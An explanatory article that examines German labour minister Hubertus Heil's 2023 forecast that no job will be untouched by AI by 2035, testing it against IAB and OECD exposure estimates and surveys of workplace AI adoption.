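# Hubertus Heil's forecast that by 2035 no job will be untouched by AI

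## What Heil said in 2023 and what he meant

Hubertus Heil, a German Social Democrat, was Federal Minister of Labour and Social Affairs from March 2018 to May 2025, first under Angela Merkel and then under Olaf Scholz. In April 2023 he forecast that by 2035 there would be no job unrelated to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning that at least some of the work in every job would involve an AI system. The forecast does not cover how many jobs AI might eliminate.

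Heil's ministry, the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs (BMAS), handles labour law, pensions and employment policy. One of its directorates-general has worked since 2018 on what the ministry calls a socially just digital transformation. In 2020 the ministry's in-house think tank, the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft, started the AI Observatory (KI-Observatorium), which studies AI in work and society.

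### The interview and the weeks around it

Heil made the remark in an interview with the Berlin daily *Der Tagesspiegel*, according to the fact-checking site EUFactcheck. Marie Hähnle of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart examined the claim for the site and rated it mostly true. Her English version reads, "By 2035, there will be no job that is unrelated to AI." Because this is a translation, the word "unrelated" may not convey Heil's exact meaning.

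ChatGPT had then been open to the public for less than five months. Italy's data protection authority blocked it at the end of March over privacy concerns and lifted the block four weeks later. On 21 April, the Bundestag's office of technology assessment published a background paper, Albrecht (2023), *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*. It describes how such language models work and their possible uses and consequences.

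Members of the Bundestag were also sending the government written questions, which ministries have to answer in writing. The far-right AfD drafted one set with ChatGPT's help, and the BMAS noted that it had written its answers without it. The federal government's reply of 14 March, *ChatGPT und die Zukunft der Arbeit* (Bundesregierung, 2023), is reserved. The ministry wrote that ChatGPT's effects on the labour market were not yet foreseeable or known, but that tasks and occupations might change, some jobs might disappear and new ones might appear. It had no findings on what ChatGPT would mean for people with medium or low qualifications, and at the time it saw no possible uses for ChatGPT in the employment agencies and jobcentres.

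On 12 April, the Bundesregierung gave a second answer, *Auswirkungen von künstlicher Intelligenz auf den deutschen Arbeitsmarkt und Sozialstaat* (2023), to the Christian Democrats, then the largest opposition group. In it, the BMAS wrote that AI was at an early stage of adoption worldwide and cited a 2022 study in which 11 percent of German companies actively used it. Because most firms and industries did not yet use AI, the ministry wrote, only early signs of its effects were visible, and it was often too early for a final judgment on particular industries, occupations or regions. The ministry did not name any occupations in response to the Christian Democrats' question about which ones AI would affect most.

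This caution only partly conflicts with Heil's forecast, made the same month, that no job would be untouched by AI by 2035. The ministry told parliament that AI's effect on the labour market depends on how widely organisations adopt it and on how far the applications they adopt replace or support what people do. Heil's forecast covers only how widely AI will spread. Someone can be confident that a technology will reach every workplace without knowing what it will do to wages there, just as people could have foreseen the office computer without foreseeing what would happen to typists.

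Some tension remains between Heil's forecast and the ministry's answers. The ministry was also more cautious than Heil about how widely AI would spread, saying that it *could* change the content of work and the profile of occupations in *almost* all fields. One company in nine uses AI, so its use would have to grow a great deal before every job involved it. Heil may have been right to expect this, but the ministry's answers did not go that far.

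### How the wording shifted

Later versions of the forecast differ from the interview by a word or two, and the differences affect what would make the forecast true. Suppose that in 2035 a self-employed roofer still lays tiles by hand but finds a third of his customers through a platform that uses AI to match tradespeople with homeowners. Heil's original sentence holds for him, since AI plays a part in how he gets work.

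The BMAS reworded the claim in a newsletter. In EUFactcheck's translation, there will be "virtually no job in Germany that does not rely on AI". Hähnle treats this as a softer claim, and in two ways it is. One job without AI anywhere would refute the original, while "virtually" allows a good many exceptions, and the newsletter's version covers only Germany. But "rely on" makes the claim stronger, because a worker can have contact with AI without relying on it. The roofer, for example, could leave the platform tomorrow and live on word of mouth. Enough tradespeople like him would refute the ministry's version but not Heil's.

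By March 2024 the forecast again had no exceptions. In *Smart factories in German industry*, written for the information portal deutschland.de, Lüber (2024) attributes to the ministry the view that by 2035 there will be no jobs at all where AI is not relevant, including jobs where nobody would expect it today. "Relevant" is a very broad word, so AI is relevant even to a roofer who never uses it if his competitors use it to send out quotes in minutes. This version of the forecast is the least informative because it is hard to think of a job in 2035 that could refute it.

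Others reported Heil's forecast as being about companies rather than jobs. *How ChatGPT & Co. are changing the way we work*, by the human resources consultancy Lurse, says that Heil expects no company to manage without AI by 2035. One AI system in the payroll department could be enough to make that true of a company of two hundred people, even if nobody else there ever has anything to do with AI. Every company in Germany could therefore use AI while most jobs remained untouched by it. The slip is easy to make because surveys of AI uptake (the share of firms or workers who use it) often count firms, as the 11 percent figure given to parliament does.

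The critic Georg Seeßlen went further and turned the forecast into a wish. In *Wie Künstliche Intelligenz Alltag, Kultur und Gesellschaft verändert*, published in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, Seeßlen (2024) writes that Heil does not *want* to see any workplace without AI in 2034. The year is off by one, but the verb matters more. It shifts the argument from whether the forecast will come true to whether anyone should want it to, and Seeßlen plainly thinks no one should.

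The change is partly excusable, because Heil was not neutral about AI. Lurse quotes him promising to try "to bring AI to the streets in Germany". But the remark that Seeßlen quotes in support is more guarded. In it, Heil says that AI, *if used well*, can make working life more humane, for instance by preventing accidents. He is expressing a hope about how employers will use AI where they have it, and he sets no target for how many jobs should involve it.

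In 2026, Heil's successor, Bärbel Bas, gave an earlier date than his 2035. She said that every job in Germany would have a link to AI by 2030, according to *Ministerin Bas*, a news report on the trade site handwerk.com.

### Contact, change or automation

Even in its original wording, the sentence can be read as a weak claim or a much stronger one. It can mean that every job will have some contact with AI. It can mean that AI will substantially change every job, so that people spend their working hours differently or need different skills. Or it can mean that AI will be able to do every job, whether or not it replaces the person who now holds it. A nurse who dictates notes to AI software has contact with AI, but if the rest of the shift goes on as before, AI has not changed the job much and has certainly not automated it.

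Heil's own examples suggest he meant that every job would come into contact with AI. In a follow-up article for the Mittelstandsverbund, an association of medium-sized businesses, he wrote that AI "is not a thing of the future", as EUFactcheck reports, and he pointed to platforms that match people with one another and to intelligent assistance systems in the skilled trades. A matching platform connects a worker with a task without changing the task, and an assistance system still needs somebody to assist. If Heil thought these examples showed his forecast already coming true, he set a low bar for calling a job "related to AI".

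Heil told the magazine *Apotheken Umschau* that AI could relieve care workers of bureaucratic tasks and so make their work more human again, but that human labour would remain irreplaceable in care. The medical news site journalmed.de carried the remarks under the title *Heil: „KI kann helfen, Pflegekräfte zu entlasten“*. On this view, AI will affect care work through its paperwork, while people continue to provide the care. His ministry took a similar line on employment as a whole. In its April answer, the Bundesregierung did not expect AI to affect the unemployment rate significantly. It conceded that a disruptive surge in the use of AI might let machines take over more tasks, but noted that AI might also create new jobs and occupations. A government that expected machines to be capable of every job by 2035 would hardly have predicted so little effect on unemployment. The wording of Heil's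 forecast also assumes that there will still be jobs in 2035.

The possibility that Heil meant substantial change is harder to dismiss. He visited the Fraunhofer Institute for Material Flow and Logistics in Dortmund on a summer tour, and Fraunhofer IML's *AI*, the institute's account of the visit, describes him as regarding AI as a basic innovation that will change the economy and people's lives as a whole. Anyone who believes that probably also believes that AI will change most jobs a good deal. But in Dortmund Heil himself said only that AI applications such as ChatGPT "will change the work of *many* employees", while in the interview he spoke of *no job* without AI. If he chose his words with any care, he expected AI to reach every job and to change the work of a large part of the workforce. One word spoken on a factory-floor tour is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of what he said.

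On the tour, Heil tried out the institute's exoskeletons, frames that warehouse workers wear to reduce strain on the back and other parts of the body. Some of the institute's researchers use AI to recognise the wearer's posture and signs of fatigue and adjust the support. With such a frame, a manual worker can have contact with AI all day while lifting the same boxes as before.

Contact with AI therefore covers a great deal, though how much depends on what counts as AI. In its April answer, the German government had endorsed the broad definition in the then-current draft of the EU's AI law. Under that definition, an AI system works with elements of autonomy, uses machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods to infer how to reach given goals, and produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes chatbots, but also much software that recommends routes or ranks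 job applications.

Workers may not notice such systems. In its March answer, the German government cited a 2021 study from the German Institute for Economic Research whose title states that workers often do not know they are working with AI-based systems. If that is right, surveys that ask people whether they use AI will underestimate their contact with it, and the forecast could come true without many workers noticing.

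Heil's forecast also covers workers who neither choose nor enjoy their contact with AI. Seeßlen describes a system called Mary, which the mineral water company Aqua Römer has used in its warehouse since 2021. Mary tells the staff which crates and pallets to move where, and collects data on how fast they work. A company agreement forbids using those data to analyse individual employees' behaviour. The warehouse staff take instructions from AI rather than using it the way an office worker uses ChatGPT. Jobs like theirs count towards the forecast as much as jobs in which AI does what Heil hoped it would, so the forecast could come true whichever kind becomes more common.

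### Where the year 2035 came from

Nobody has publicly explained why the forecast names 2035. EUFactcheck traces the forecast to projections by experts at the labour ministry (BMAS), particularly its think tank and AI Observatory, who use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. In an answer to parliament on strategic foresight, the federal government similarly wrote that the think tank's role is to recognise political, social and technological developments early and analyse them continuously and across disciplines. The ministry hired outside help for this work through a Europe-wide tender.

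According to the Bundesregierung, about 25 people in the think tank and the ministry's central department were working on AI and the labour market. Horizon scanning can suggest that AI is heading into skilled trades or nursing, but it is poorly suited to predicting a date. Predicting when the last job will have contact with AI requires a measure of how many jobs have it now, an estimate of how fast that share is growing, and a reason to think that growth will not stall among the jobs that are hardest to reach. When Hähnle asked for the data behind 2035, the BMAS and its associated institutions supplied none. EUFactcheck leaves open whether solid data exist and suggests treating the year as a symbolic milestone.

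The ministry did have older projections. In March 2023 the Bundesregierung pointed parliament to a "digitalised working world" scenario, calculated in January 2019 for the BMAS's monitoring of skilled labour, which includes assumptions about how far machines could automate each occupation. Such assumptions could inform a guess about where AI will turn up, but they describe what machines might be able to do, and an occupation can be easy to automate in theory for years before any employer buys the software.

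The Christian Democrats asked if the ministry knew of any studies on whether AI would reduce the shortage of skilled workers over the coming twenty years, a period that runs well past 2035. The federal government replied that AI could ease shortages in occupations with too few workers, but it cited no study covering that period and gave no date. If the ministry had a dated projection of AI's spread through German workplaces in April 2023, it did not mention it in the reply.

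## How IAB and OECD estimates compare with the forecast

The labour ministry gave no figures to support the year 2035, but economists had been estimating for years how much of people's work machines could do. The best-known German estimates come from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes international ones. Both organisations estimate exposure or a similar measure. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or assist with, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

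### The IAB's substitution potential

Every three years from 2013 to 2022, the IAB estimated what it calls substitution potential, the share of an occupation's core tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could already do. Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026) describe the method in *Sachsen-Anhalt im Strukturwandel*. It starts with BERUFENET, the Federal Employment Agency's database of about 4,600 occupations. Specialists identify each occupation's core tasks from training regulations and job advertisements. Three coders then independently judge whether an existing program or machine could do each of more than 9,000 tasks without human help, ignoring cost, law and ethics. The IAB classes a substitution potential above 70 percent as high and one of 30 percent or less as low.

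The IAB rates each occupation by the share of its core tasks that machines could do. The coders judged that machines could do both of a shorthand typist's core tasks, or 100 percent, and two of the four core tasks of an audio typist, who types from recordings, or 50 percent. The IAB puts the two occupations in one category and takes the plain average, 75 percent. For larger groups, it weights each category by its number of employees.

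The example also shows how rough the ratings can be. The two audio typist tasks rated as ones machines could not do are typing at a moderate speed and typing fast. Kropp and colleagues concede that individual ratings are open to criticism but trust the method in aggregate. The IAB also has no data on how long each task takes, so it counts a task that fills most of the day the same as one that takes ten minutes.

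On this measure, machines could do 55.0 percent of core tasks across the German workforce, 14.5 percentage points more than in 2013. Occupations differ enormously, as these national values from Kropp and colleagues show:

| Occupation | Core tasks that machines could do |
|---|---|
| Childcare worker | 0% |
| Nurse | 10% |
| Lorry driver | 36% |
| Security guard | 48% |
| Office clerk or secretary | 82% |
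| Warehouse helper | 85% |
| Accounting specialist | 92% |
| Chemical or pharmaceutical technician | 98% |

Substitution potential varies just as widely between broad occupational groups. It is about 88 percent in manufacturing occupations, 68 percent in business management and administration, just over a quarter in health occupations, and less than 14 percent in social and cultural services. Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus (2024) found in *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* that 38 percent of employees, about 13 million people, worked in occupations with high substitution potential in 2022, up from 34 percent in 2019.

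Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, was the main reason for the rise. It raised the figure for software developers by about 30 percentage points. The figure for occupations that usually require a university degree rose by almost 10 points to 36 percent, while the figure for unskilled helpers stayed roughly level at 57 percent. Even so, the figures for about half of all occupations did not change between 2019 and 2022. Kropp and colleagues still relied on the 2022 figures in 2026, although these are almost certainly too low after four years of rapid progress in AI.

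Substitution potential covers all computer technology, so it is poorly suited to testing a forecast about AI. The figure for dental technicians rose from just under 20 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2022 because the coders now think machines can make bite templates, model teeth and cast metal. A laboratory could automate some of that work without AI. Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) note in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that Germany has hardly any data on which tasks in each occupation AI in particular could replace.

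In another respect, the measure is too narrow for Heil's forecast. It counts a task only if a machine could do all of it, whereas AI touches a job as soon as it helps with part of the work. Childcare workers score zero, but AI already touches the job of one who uses a chatbot to draft a letter to parents. The IAB's figures could therefore understate AI's reach in nurseries, though they could overstate it in dental laboratories.

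The IAB and OECD estimates do not measure job losses. The number of warehouse helpers in Saxony-Anhalt grew by 5,700 between 2013 and 2024, although machines could already do 66 percent of their core tasks in 2013. Across Germany, employment has tended to grow more slowly in occupations with high substitution potential.

### The OECD's two measures

The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2023* came out in July 2023, three months after Heil's interview. Its best-known figure is that 27 percent of employment, on average across member countries, is in the occupations at highest risk of automation. For this estimate, the OECD's researchers asked experts how well current technology could replicate about a hundred human skills and abilities. They put an occupation in the highest-risk group if it relied on more than 25 of these that the experts thought were easy to automate. Like the IAB, they included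 robots and ordinary software as well as AI.

The same report has a separate measure of exposure to AI, based on work by the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They took areas in which AI had been improving, such as image recognition and translation, and matched them with the abilities each occupation requires. Managers, scientists and engineers rank near the top, and cleaners and farm labourers near the bottom. Because the measure only ranks occupations, it has no natural threshold for calling one "exposed", and someone has to choose a threshold before the share of exposed workers can be calculated.

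Automation risk is high in production, transport and farming, while AI exposure is highest in professional and managerial work. The 27 percent figure refers to automation risk, not to the share of jobs that AI will affect or destroy. The OECD reported little evidence at that time that AI had reduced employment.

The OECD's 2024 *Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany* assesses how well the country is carrying out its national AI strategy. It has a chapter on the world of work and draws on a research programme that Heil's ministry supported. It mainly reviews policy, including training, so it is less useful for testing a forecast about every job.

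### The 80 percent estimate and later work

The estimate that sounds most like Heil's forecast comes from a US study that appeared a few weeks before his interview. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least 10 percent of the tasks. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

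"GPTs are GPTs" used a US government database that lists the tasks of about a thousand occupations. Human raters and, separately, the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. The central estimate gives half weight to tasks for which the model would need additional software built around it. This test is much easier to pass than the IAB's, because the model only has to save half the time and a person can still do the rest.

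Eloundou and colleagues found that 80 percent of workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed. When they raised the threshold to half of tasks, the share fell to 19 percent. They also listed 34 occupations in which they found no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons and short-order cooks. Their study leaves out AI that does not depend on language models, such as a camera system that sorts plates, but for chatbots and the software built on them, it does not support the claim that no job will be untouched.

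Later researchers have mostly used stricter thresholds and reached lower estimates. In *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024*, the OECD applied a similar test and counted workers as exposed if generative AI could halve the time needed for at least 20 percent of their tasks. About 26 percent of workers in its member countries met that threshold, and only 1 percent would have met a threshold of half their tasks. The OECD expected the 26 percent to rise to as much as 70 percent as companies built generative AI into other software.

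In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization (2025) estimate that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3 percent are in the most exposed group. Kropp and colleagues report that the ILO exposure index fits recent changes in the IAB's ratings well. Handa and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic measured use instead by matching millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to occupational tasks. In about 36 percent of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. But a task counts once enough people anywhere use Claude for it, so the figure does not show how many workers in an occupation use it.

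### A worked example

Much of the difference between these numbers comes from how researchers add up the tasks. In an imaginary country, bookkeepers, cooks and roofers are three occupations of equal size, each with ten core tasks. AI could do or help with eight of the bookkeepers' tasks, three of the cooks' and one of the roofers', perhaps writing quotes for customers.

Using the IAB's cut-off of 70 percent, 33 percent of workers are highly exposed, because only the bookkeepers count. Average exposure across the three occupations is 40 percent, because twelve of the thirty tasks are exposed. The share of workers in an occupation with at least one task that AI could touch is 100 percent. All three figures are correct, and they are based on the same assessment of each task.

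Small changes to the cut-off also change the result. The roofers barely meet the 10 percent threshold that Eloundou and colleagues used, which puts the share counted as affected at 100 percent. The share falls to 67 percent under the OECD's 20 percent threshold because the roofers no longer qualify.

Heil's forecast resembles the count that gives 100 percent, because it holds for a job if AI affects any part of it. A finding that only a quarter or a third of workers are highly exposed therefore does not refute his forecast.

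### The IAB's 2025 scenario

Exposure figures are not tied to a date. The IAB has since published a study that projects AI's effects on growth and employment, but not how many jobs AI will touch. Zika and colleagues compared two scenarios for the German economy over 15 years. The baseline continues past trends, including an ageing population and ordinary digitalisation. In the other scenario, firms adopt AI much more widely. Both scenarios use the same economic model, so any difference in the results comes from the assumptions about AI.

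Those assumptions are that computing capacity for AI in German data centres rises from 375 megawatts in 2024 to just over 15,000, and that firms invest in data, software and training before they see much benefit. Over the 15 years, the industries that adopt AI fastest are assumed to raise their labour productivity by up to 20 percent, save up to 15 percent on materials and bought-in services, and gain up to 25 percent in extra demand through new products and business models. Slower industries would get a fraction of these gains, and get them later.

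With these inputs, the economy grows an average of 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in the baseline, which adds up to 4.5 trillion euros. After 15 years, total employment is almost the same as in the baseline, but about 790,000 of the baseline's jobs are missing and about 790,000 others exist instead. IT and information services employ about 110,000 more people, and business support services, which include call centres and secretarial work, about 120,000 fewer.

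In the study, employment is about 50,000 above the baseline in the first year, because workers are needed to build the infrastructure, and almost 100,000 below it in the fifth. It is still about 80,000 below the baseline in the tenth year, which is around 2035 counting from the study's publication. The later recovery depends heavily on the new business models. Zika and colleagues warn that the effect on jobs would be clearly more negative if German firms failed to develop them or fell behind foreign competitors.

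Losses of 790,000 jobs would amount to less than 2 percent of employment in Germany, where about 46 million people work. By the IAB's other measure, 38 percent of employees are in occupations with high substitution potential. The gap illustrates how little one can infer about job losses from an exposure figure. Its size depends on the assumptions, though, and a 20 percent ceiling on productivity gains over 15 years looks cautious if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

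Zika and colleagues judged it very likely that 43 of 63 industries would apply AI, and expected adoption to be very fast in 11 of these and slow in seven. They assumed no increase in AI use in the other 20. The IAB projection therefore does not assume that AI will spread through every industry, even though it extends about five years beyond 2035. This does not contradict Heil outright, because every employee in an industry could have some contact with AI even if the industry uses it too little to affect an economic model.

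### Nahles's use of the figures

Andrea Nahles, head of the Federal Employment Agency and labour minister from 2013 to 2017, brought the figures to a wider public in November 2026. She told the business daily *Handelsblatt* that AI would eliminate about 800,000 jobs in Germany over the next 15 years and create a similar number. A week earlier, the government and her agency had rejected warnings of mass job losses, according to *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI* (2026).

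Her numbers match the study's, but she presented them with more confidence. The news agency dpa-AFX quotes her in *Nahles* (2026) as saying "Wir prognostizieren", or "we forecast". Zika and colleagues write that they wanted to estimate possible orders of magnitude and that their scenario is not meant to give accurate answers about the future. Their 790,000 lost jobs are also measured against a baseline in which 4.0 million jobs disappear and 3.1 million new ones appear between 2023 and 2040, with the overall decline due mainly to the ageing population. A listener who heard only "800,000 jobs" could easily think that AI was the largest cause of change in the job market.

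Nahles also came close to Heil's forecast. She said that manual trades and less skilled jobs were more resistant to AI, but that essentially nobody was exempt any longer, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya’da yapay zekanın 15 yılda 800 bin işi değiştirmesi bekleniyor*, a Turkish report on the interview. She was talking about the upheaval as a whole, which can affect people who never have contact with AI. In the IAB's scenario, for example, hotels and restaurants employ more people because the economy grows faster, so a waiter could have a job because of AI without encountering it at work.

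### From exposed occupations to every job

All of these estimates describe occupations, whereas Heil spoke of jobs. If half of the roofers in the imaginary country never write quotes because their boss does it, one worker in six has no exposed task, although the occupational statistics still show 100 percent exposure. The roofers who do write quotes may still do so by hand, since exposure means only that AI could help. Finding out whether it does requires surveys of actual use.

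Workers can also have contact with AI in jobs with low exposure. The warehouse workers at Aqua Römer, who take instructions from a system called Mary, would have contact with AI even if no machine could move crates. So would a cleaner whose employer plans her route with AI, or a childcare worker whose shifts AI schedules. Lists of core tasks leave out almost all of this contact because they include only what workers themselves do.

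High exposure makes Heil's forecast plausible for much of the workforce. It would be surprising if many accountants or office clerks still worked without any AI in 2035. But the forecast allows no exceptions, so its truth depends on workers with low exposure, such as dishwashers, stonemasons and childcare workers. If AI reaches them, it will probably be through their paperwork, their equipment or their employer's planning software. If the average exposure of German jobs rose from 55 to 75 percent but the whole increase were in offices, the forecast would not be much more likely to come true.

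## Use of AI at work since 2023 and reactions to the forecast

Exposure estimates cover what AI could do at work, not who uses it. Researchers have run many surveys of actual use in Germany since Heil's interview. Use has risen fast in every survey that tracked it over time. The totals differ widely between surveys, partly because some count firms and others count workers.

### Uptake among firms

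The Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) surveys firms with at least ten employees. About 12 percent of them used AI in 2023 and 26 percent in 2025. The share reached 37 percent in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Drawing on the same survey, Knauth reports in *Deutsche Firmen nutzen KI immer häufiger* (2026) that 73 percent of firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 33 percent of those with 10 to 49.

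Firms use AI mainly for office work. Of the firms that use it, 35 percent do so in marketing or sales, 31 percent in administration and 28 percent in accounting and finance. A building firm whose bookkeeper uses AI counts among the 37 percent of firms that use AI, even if its bricklayers never come across it.

Only 18 percent of the firms without AI had ever considered using it. Those that had considered it held back for reasons such as data protection, cost, unclear legal consequences or a lack of information. The firms that had not considered it make up about half of all firms surveyed, so Heil's forecast depends on many employers taking up AI by 2035.

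Destatis leaves out the smallest businesses, but the state development bank KfW includes them. KfW Research's *Small and medium-sized enterprises are increasingly using artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 20 percent of small and medium-sized firms used AI between 2022 and 2024, up from 4 percent between 2016 and 2018. Among businesses with fewer than five employees, where a single user is a large part of the staff, the figure was 19 percent.

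Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) studied only generative AI, using the IAB's regular survey of establishments, which are individual sites such as a branch or a workshop. The share of establishments using generative AI rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2025, and most of those using it relied on freely available tools. Another 9 percent planned to use it, according to IAB's *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026), which leaves 67 percent that neither used it nor planned to.

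The highest figure comes from Bitkom, the digital industry's association. Its *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) reports that 57 percent of companies use AI, almost three times as many as two years earlier and 20 percentage points more than Destatis reported ten weeks later. Nine in ten of the companies in Bitkom's report also think they are only at the beginning with AI.

### Uptake among workers

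Two large surveys questioned German workers within about a year of each other and produced very different results. Around the start of 2024, the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) and the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) conducted telephone interviews with 20,006 people who worked at least ten hours a week and were not apprentices. The interviewers asked them whether they used AI-based technologies at work, for example to recognise and process speech, images or text automatically. Among employees aged up to 67, 20 percent said yes.

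The other survey, DiWaBe 2.0, is a joint project of the same two institutes, the IAB and the economic research centre ZEW, funded by the BMAS. It covered about 9,800 employees in 2024, and 62.1 percent of them used AI, according to *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a special issue of the newsletter of the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB).

The difference is probably due to what people recognise as AI. The DiWaBe researchers define it broadly, as technology that lets programs and machines do tasks on their own that would normally need human intelligence. About half of the employees they counted as users, 31.7 percent of all employees, had used tools such as translation programs at a steady level for at least five years. The other half, 30.4 percent of all employees, had increased their use over that time and more often used generative AI. A purchasing clerk who has run suppliers' emails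 through a translation program since 2018 might tell a telephone interviewer that she does not use AI, but the DiWaBe researchers would count her as a user.

In February 2026 the DGB stated in a newsletter that more than half of employees in Germany already used AI at work, often unofficially, such as through private accounts. The newsletter also reports the DiWaBe result. If the statement is based on that result, it describes 2024 and is probably too low by now. DiWaBe supports the point about unofficial use. Even among employees who had increased their use, the employer had officially introduced the most important application in only 48.6 percent of cases. Managers who answer surveys for their firm may not know about the applications it did not introduce.

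In 2026, 42 percent of people aged 16 to 74 in Germany had used generative AI in the previous three months, but only 19 percent had used it for work, according to Destatis' *42 % der 16- bis 74-Jährigen in Deutschland nutzen 2026 generative KI-Tools*. The age group includes pensioners and students, so the share among people with jobs must be higher, probably about a quarter.

The surveys agree more closely on who uses AI least. In the BIBB/BAuA survey, 29 percent of employees who did mainly analytical work used AI, compared with 25 percent of those who mainly dealt with people and between 7 and 8 percent of those who did mainly manual or routine clerical work. DiWaBe found low use in farming, construction, cleaning and logistics. Almost 80 percent of employees with a degree or a master craftsman's qualification used AI, but only about a third of those with no vocational qualification did.

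DiWaBe also asked employees how much AI took over their tasks, on a scale from 0 to 4, with non-users counted as 0. The average was 1.25, with scores of 2.04 in advertising and media occupations, 0.56 among drivers and 0.32 among building workers. So far, uptake has followed exposure fairly closely. For Heil's forecast to come true, AI would have to reach mostly the workers it has reached least so far.

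### Contact that surveys miss

These surveys recorded the AI that people said they used, but a good deal of AI at work operates without workers using it directly. Some of it is built into ordinary software, including programs that firms already had before suppliers added AI, and workers may not notice it. Other systems run in the background, and workers see only the resulting shift plan or list of jobs for the day.

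The metalworkers' union IG Metall surveyed works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within German companies and have legal rights over new technology. According to the DGB, AI was in use at 27 percent of the 2,600 companies covered, and at 75 percent of those with at least 3,000 employees. Fifteen percent used it to plan production and 18 percent to help select job applicants, apparently as shares of the companies with AI. Surveys that ask workers whether they use AI could miss some of these effects, since an assembly worker whose tasks follow an AI-made production plan could truthfully answer no.

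The production plan should count as contact with AI, because the worker's day depends on it. It is less clear that AI used in hiring counts. Seeßlen suspects that many people would be surprised to learn why their application was rejected, and by whom. But a program that screens cleaners' applications is part of the recruiter's work, and the cleaner's own work may involve no AI at all. Heil's wording, that no job would be "unrelated" to AI, is loose enough to include the screening program too.

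The more broadly contact with AI is defined, the closer the forecast comes to being true, even if nobody's work changes. Roughly three-quarters of German workers still don't deliberately use generative AI, but few jobs may be untouched if the definition includes a delivery driver's traffic predictions and an office worker's spam filter. Surveys can also overstate AI use, since people may call any clever software AI.

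### The "mostly true" verdict

EUFactcheck rated Heil's claim "mostly true" before the 2026 figures existed. Marie Hähnle's evidence combined surveys, exposure studies and expert opinion, but little of it concerned actual use. One of the surveys, by the consultancy PwC, covered 2,000 professionals aged 19 to 65. According to Hähnle, 45 percent of German companies used AI, and 38 percent of employees used AI tools for tasks such as editing or translating text.

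The rest of the evidence is about potential. Hähnle cites the 80 percent estimate from *GPTs are GPTs* and an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that machines could automate up to 27 percent of tasks. McKinsey also expected up to 12 million people in Europe to change jobs by 2030, including about 3 million in Germany, which would be 7 percent of German employment. That forecast is about people changing jobs, whereas Heil was speaking of AI reaching the jobs they have.

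An IAB report from 2023 fits the verdict less well. Hähnle notes that it found much lower potential for automation in social work and healthcare than in manufacturing and IT, which gives little support to a claim about all sectors. Hähnle also quotes two people who looked ahead to 2035, but neither predicts that AI will touch every job. The cyberneticist Klaus Henning expects AI to become far more mature and widespread by then, and the former technology executive Joseph Azar thinks it could transform most jobs or make them obsolete.

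Hähnle concedes that nobody can definitively predict that every job will be affected, and she writes that 2035 is best understood as symbolic. But "no job" and "2035" are the two parts of Heil's sentence that anyone could check. Without them, he claims only that AI will spread to a great many occupations, which Hähnle's evidence supports well. "Plausible but unproven" would have been a better rating for what he actually said, especially as his ministry had supplied no data for the date.

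### Critics, unions and researchers

Seeßlen also responds to Heil by name, but he disputes the minister's hopes. In *Jungle World* he argues that employers introduce AI where higher productivity turns into profit fastest, and that making work more humane gives them no competitive advantage, even in medicine and care. He writes that one begins to suspect an AI is doing the talking for Heil and his colleagues.

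Yet Seeßlen nearly accepts the forecast. He thinks that jobs at Uber, Amazon, supermarkets and pizza delivery services will soon be unimaginable without AI, although the surveys find little AI use in manual and service jobs like these. He objects that AI will push and monitor such workers. The argument from competition goes too far, because preventing accidents saves employers money, and firms short of nurses have a reason to make nursing less exhausting. But he is right that we can't infer from the spread of AI into a job whether the job gets better.

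Sabine Pfeiffer, a sociologist of technology and work at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, spoke to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in August 2025 for a series on the world in 2035. She did not mention Heil. The Bavarian digital research institute bidt, of which she is a director, summarises the conversation in *SZ interview with sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer*. She expects neither mass unemployment nor the disappearance of whole industries, and says that humans will still be ahead of AI in 2035. Part of her reasoning is that faulty AI-made content will spread online and people will trust AI less. AI's progress since the interview has weakened that argument.

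Pfeiffer's main example fits Heil's forecast. A doctor's surgery could use AI to book appointments, she says, but it would still need medical assistants to take blood pressure and hand out medication. Those assistants would work from an appointment list that AI had drawn up, so AI would affect their jobs without replacing anyone.

The DGB newsletter does not respond to Heil either. Instead, it attacks predictions that work itself will end, and argues that the people who make them often profit from disruption. It also says constant announcements that no job is *safe* create insecurity among employees. To caution against forecasts with fixed dates, it recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, yet radiologists are still in demand. The example also shows that AI can touch a job without eliminating it, since AI does help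 to read medical scans.

Enzo Weber, an economist at the IAB, has advised young people not to choose a skilled trade just because they fear AI. In *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI*, he recommends that they enter an occupation strongly affected by AI and build a future there. If Heil is right, AI will affect the trades too, although it will probably affect a roofer's work less than an accountant's.

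### From 2035 to 2030

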